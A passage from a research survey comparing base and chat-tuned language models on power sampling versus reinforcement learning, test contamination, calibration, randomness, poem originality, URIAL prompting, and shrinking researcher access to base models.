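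Each attempt rewrites about half of the text on average. For a solution of T tokens, with N attempts per block of B tokens, the method generates roughly NT/(4B) times as many tokens as writing the solution once. With their average length of 679 tokens, this is

10 × 679 / (4 × 192) ≈ 8.84

The multiple grows with length, so a solution ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens at the same block size.

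The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 base models. HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The reinforcement learning used only MATH problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
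| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

The method came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. But of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500, 19.4 came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, and the elaborate part of the method added the other 5.8. Ordinary sampling was another weak baseline. When the comparison is with low-temperature sampling instead, the gain from reinforcement learning falls from 28.9 points to 9.5.

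The scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval and GPQA are identical for both models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Karan and Du also list Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as a base model, although it is instruction-tuned, and it shows their largest improvement (51.9 points on HumanEval).

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability or only makes a model's existing good solutions more frequent. Karan and Du's results fit the second view. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) fits the first, because it found that reinforcement learning also raised the share of problems that unfinished base models solved at least once in 32 tries.

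Several papers in 2026 tried to reduce the compute the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution but generates text one token at a time, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model's uncertainty is high. The original method chooses positions uniformly, which wastes compute because the model's uncertainty is very low for most tokens.

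The gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to the newer Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 2025 contest, the method scored 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for always taking the most likely token. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the scores were 10.00% and 11.11%, respectively. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% under standard sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1%. These increases may be a side effect of favouring likely text, because once a model starts repeating itself, more repetition is very likely.

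### Gains that remain with better baselines

Reinforcement learning still produced gains after the baselines were corrected. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same set-up as the base model. On MATH500 they scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, which is 12 to 15 points above the base model's 64.3%. The gains would be 7 to 10 points against the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got by prompting the base model with the question alone.

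The clearest case is Open Reasoner Zero, a further-trained version of the general Qwen2.5-7B model. It scored 83.9% on MATH500 and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.6% and 0% for the base model. A better prompt for the base model might narrow these differences but is unlikely to remove them.

Other results were less robust. Two of the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved clearly on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 all three stayed within about two points of the untrained model. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on such small tests varied widely between runs, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs.

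Prompt effects also differ between model families. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were most accurate with their chat templates. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and OLMo models gained little from misleading rewards and sometimes got worse. Qwen2.5-Math may have been unusually easy to improve because it often repeated itself. Wang and colleagues saw repetition in only about 2% of outputs from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and training on 1,209 problems raised its MATH500 score by less than five points.

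### Whether the models had seen the test questions

Qwen2.5-Math may also have done well on the bare questions because some of them were in its training data. A model is most likely to reproduce a memorised solution when the prompt matches the original document, and a chat template disrupts that match. Contamination could therefore produce the same pattern as general training on questions and answers.

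There is good evidence that the model had seen many of the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test parts of MATH are similar. But a model can memorise a question without its solution, so the reconstruction rates don't show how much of the score came from recall.

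*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that recall explains the gains from misleading rewards. After such training, the contaminated model predicted the answers better but the questions worse, as if it had learned to retrieve stored answers directly. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* instead attributes the gains to a bias in the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. This limit favours behaviours that are already common, such as writing code. *Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family can improve under poor rewards, and considers the question open.

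AIME 2025 provides a partial check for memorization, since its problems appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the gains from misleading rewards largely vanished on this test, while rewarding correct answers still had a clear advantage. Prompting may have helped even on these new problems. The untrained 7B model scored 13.3% with the sail problem in its prompt, up from 6.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30, averaged over eight runs.

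## Abilities that weaken when a base model is tuned for chat

Tuning usually raises test scores, but the chat versions did worse than their base models at picking out real neuroscience abstracts and solving chess puzzles. To find out what else tuning weakens, researchers compare a base model with its tuned versions and word the prompt to suit each. The clearest losses are in tasks where a single best answer is not enough, such as estimating how likely an answer is to be right, choosing at random and writing in varied ways.

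### Confidence before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 10 points. A model can have a low calibration error and still get few answers right, as long as its confidence is low too.

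The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that tuning worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. But researchers had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so the format could have caused the worse calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two. The study gave six base models and their tuned versions multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the four answer letters. Each tuned model ran twice, once with its chat template and once with the same plain text as the base model. The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points.

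| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | Error, base | Error, tuned without template | Error, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
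| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, the error rose 16 points, from 6 to 22. Tuning alone accounted for 13 of those points, and the template added less than three.

Part of the remaining calibration problem depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn, the tuned models' confidence in it fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the confidence measure, and calibration improved.

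The base models' calibration also depends on how it is measured. When the researchers asked whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability the models assigned to "true", the base models' average error was about 10 points. When they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the error was 39 points. The tuned models did worse with both methods, at 29 and 61 points respectively. An evaluator who only asks models how sure they are would therefore greatly underestimate how well calibrated the base models can be.

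### Why prediction rewards honest odds

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training on text should produce calibration. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the model's prediction error. If the change is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

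The arithmetic is simple with two possible answers. If the favoured answer is right with frequency a and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is

−[a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when q = a. With a = 0.6, it is 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.696 at q = 0.7.

Reinforcement learning that rewards each correct answer favours complete certainty, even when the evidence doesn't support it. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the other has a 40% chance, a model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the more likely answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward.

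Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on free-form questions, using base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt contained five solved examples. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those below one billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident.

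They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example responses, left calibration fairly good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, made it much worse. This fits the explanation, since supervised fine-tuning still rewards accurate prediction and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

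Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but they became underconfident rather than overconfident. On school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected some miscalibration here, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

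Tuning may also make confidence depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave paraphrased questions to Llama 2 and its chat version, and found that differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of total variation in the chat model than in the base model. That share could be larger because the chat model varies less when it answers the same wording repeatedly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only base models are sensitive to prompts.

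### Random numbers and simple games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from the Tulu 3 recipe: one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. Prompts for the tuned models used their usual chat markers, while the base models received plain text, sometimes with the instruction reworded to fit a document.

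When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do. Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but their distributions were much more even. The tuned models' chi-squared distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten or more times that of the base models. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't fix this in the 8B models, because much of the extra randomness produced outputs that weren't valid numbers.

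The tuned models did better when they wrote ten numbers in a row. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 against 29, but they did so partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models, as expected from random draws, but zero for every tuned model.

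A predictable player is easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

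| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models played more randomly than the tuned models in every comparison but were well short of random play. In rock-paper-scissors, the Tulu models with only supervised fine-tuning nearly matched the base models. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models didn't show consistently.

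### Original poems and pleasant ones

As a writing test, West and Potts had three of the 70B models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant, or which they preferred. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each model.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
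| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem begins with adenosine and ends by telling the brain to wake up. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two open with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model won all four contests, which would happen only about once in 81 times if the three models were equally original. The contests covered only four topics, though, so the result is weak evidence about longer writing.

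People's preferences among the poems correlated more with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). Much of tuning relies on human preferences, so models may lose originality because raters don't reward it. The base model's poems were the least popular overall, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15.

The tuning stage that most reduces output variety depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked several models tuned from the same base. The one trained to reason at length lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, after which it had 36% of the base model's variety on grade-school mathematics. An instruction-following version lost most at the DPO stage. A model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base kept at least 71% of the base's variety on every task, with a median of 94%.

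Some of this lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer kinds of wrong solution. The reasoning model answered 92% of the grade-school problems correctly after supervised fine-tuning. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the loss of variety in poems or random numbers, however.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

The superficial alignment hypothesis runs counter to these results. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it how to present them. If so, a suitable prompt should make a base model answer about as well as its tuned version.

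Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model's predictions with its chat-tuned version's answers. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, then had the base model predict each token of those answers from the text before it. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. Most of the differences involved style or safety, with words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they became rarer later in the answer.

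This measure understates the difference between the two models, because the base model always continued from what the chat model had already written. An 8% rate also means about 16 unlikely tokens in a 200-token answer, and one of them might be the "cannot" that turns the answer into a refusal.

The URIAL prompting method is a stronger test. It puts about 1,000 tokens in front of every request, made up of a general description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples. The examples cover renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The example answers are polite and detailed, often with numbered points, and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

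| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Base models prompted with URIAL beat their tuned versions in two of the three comparisons. Lin and colleagues also found facts that seemed to have been lost in tuning. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while Mistral-7B-Instruct denied it.

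Presentation accounts for part of the scores. Plain examples raised Llama-2-7b's score only to 3.18, with answers averaging 87 words, compared with 200 for URIAL. Longer answers can be more useful, but judges may also like the style. Lin and colleagues warned that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require tuning.

### Where the prompt falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and scores each answer out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the GPT-4 base model through a programme for researchers.

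| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had also used, again came close to its tuned version, but the newer models did not. Scores on follow-up questions were especially low, partly because URIAL's examples contain none. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best prompt they tried reached 6.71, still a full point below the tuned version.

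The sampling settings also account for some of the improvement credited to URIAL. Lin and colleagues used settings that always pick the most likely token and discourage repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Examples with wrong answers did far more harm here than in the classification tests by Min and colleagues. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first answer, but it scored only 2.13 when Zhao and colleagues paired each example question with the answer to a different one. A wrong label such as "positive" can still show the format, but an answer to a different question teaches the model to ignore what was asked.

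Tuning also appears to add more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 training examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning continued to improve with more examples. After the first 100, a model could still give wrong answers in the right style and format.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the dispute into a question of quantity. They define the difficulty of a task T as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ when it can use a model with parameters θ:

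C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

An ability lies close to the surface if a short program, which may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, brings it out. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks. Getting the best results from a base model typically took megabytes or even gigabytes, while tuned models reached the same level with far shorter programs.

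On this account, both sides are partly right. Pretraining makes good performance possible, and tuning makes it much easier to reach. A 1,000-token prompt holds only a few kilobytes, so it can't supply everything that tuning does. But these program lengths are upper limits, because someone may find a shorter program.

### Lost, hidden or replaced

As with chess, a tuned model may do worse than its base model because it has lost the ability, because the chat format hides the ability, or because tuning made it favour a different kind of answer. A chat score alone can't show which explanation is right, but further tests can.

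| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The ability is lost | The tuned model fails with many suitable prompts, with and without the template, and its probabilities no longer contain the information |
| Chat hides the ability | The same tuned model succeeds when only the format changes |
| Tuning favours another kind of answer | The tuned model succeeds when the request names the quality being tested |

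The best evidence that some of the base model's variety is hidden rather than lost comes from experiments that remove the chat template. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), tuned models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. With the template, most described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also wrote about mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. *The Price of Format* (2025) likewise found that chat templates reduce variety, though it relied on automatic measures. Neither result shows that removing the template restores all of the base model's variety.

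Changing the request can help recover variety even inside a chat. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses with a probability for each. The paper also reports recovering variety by putting some of the base model's layers back into the tuned model. This suggests that the change is partly confined to certain layers, but because the restored layers came from the base model, it doesn't show that the tuned model had kept the ability.

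*Sample What You Say* (2026) reports a study of random choice by Jang and colleagues in which tuned models still described the requested distribution correctly but gave almost the same answer each time they were asked for a single draw from it. West and Potts didn't run their tuned models without chat markers, so their experiments can't show how much of the problem came from the chat format.

The poems look most like a change in what the model tends to write, because the tuned models beat the base model on pleasantness. Asking the tuned models for the strangest good poem they can write would test this directly. If they matched the base model on originality, that would show they hadn't lost the ability.

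Calibration looks more like a real loss, since removing the template restored only about a sixth of what was lost. But the tuned model's confidence scores, though distorted, may still contain useful information about which answers are right. If the model is right 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and 50% of the time when it reports 90%, a simple conversion table would correct its estimates. The information itself would be lost only if the corrected scores separated right from wrong answers less well than the base model's scores do.

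### Who can still run these tests

All of these comparisons require a base model, and most also require control over the exact text the model receives. Researchers still have both for several open families. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in 2026. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, for which they could also compare stages of training. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so their use does not show that every developer still publishes base weights for new models.

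In 2023, OpenAI said it had no plans to release new models publicly through its completions interface. It shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 on schedule in September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI also scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 for removal that October. Its policy sometimes allows dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a few customers may still have access.

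Outsiders can no longer use the ordinary API to check whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess play depended on the header, or to try new prompts on davinci-002. For a newer model that a company offers only through chat, they can measure overconfidence or a tendency to pick the number 7, but they can't remove the chat template or compare the model with its base version.
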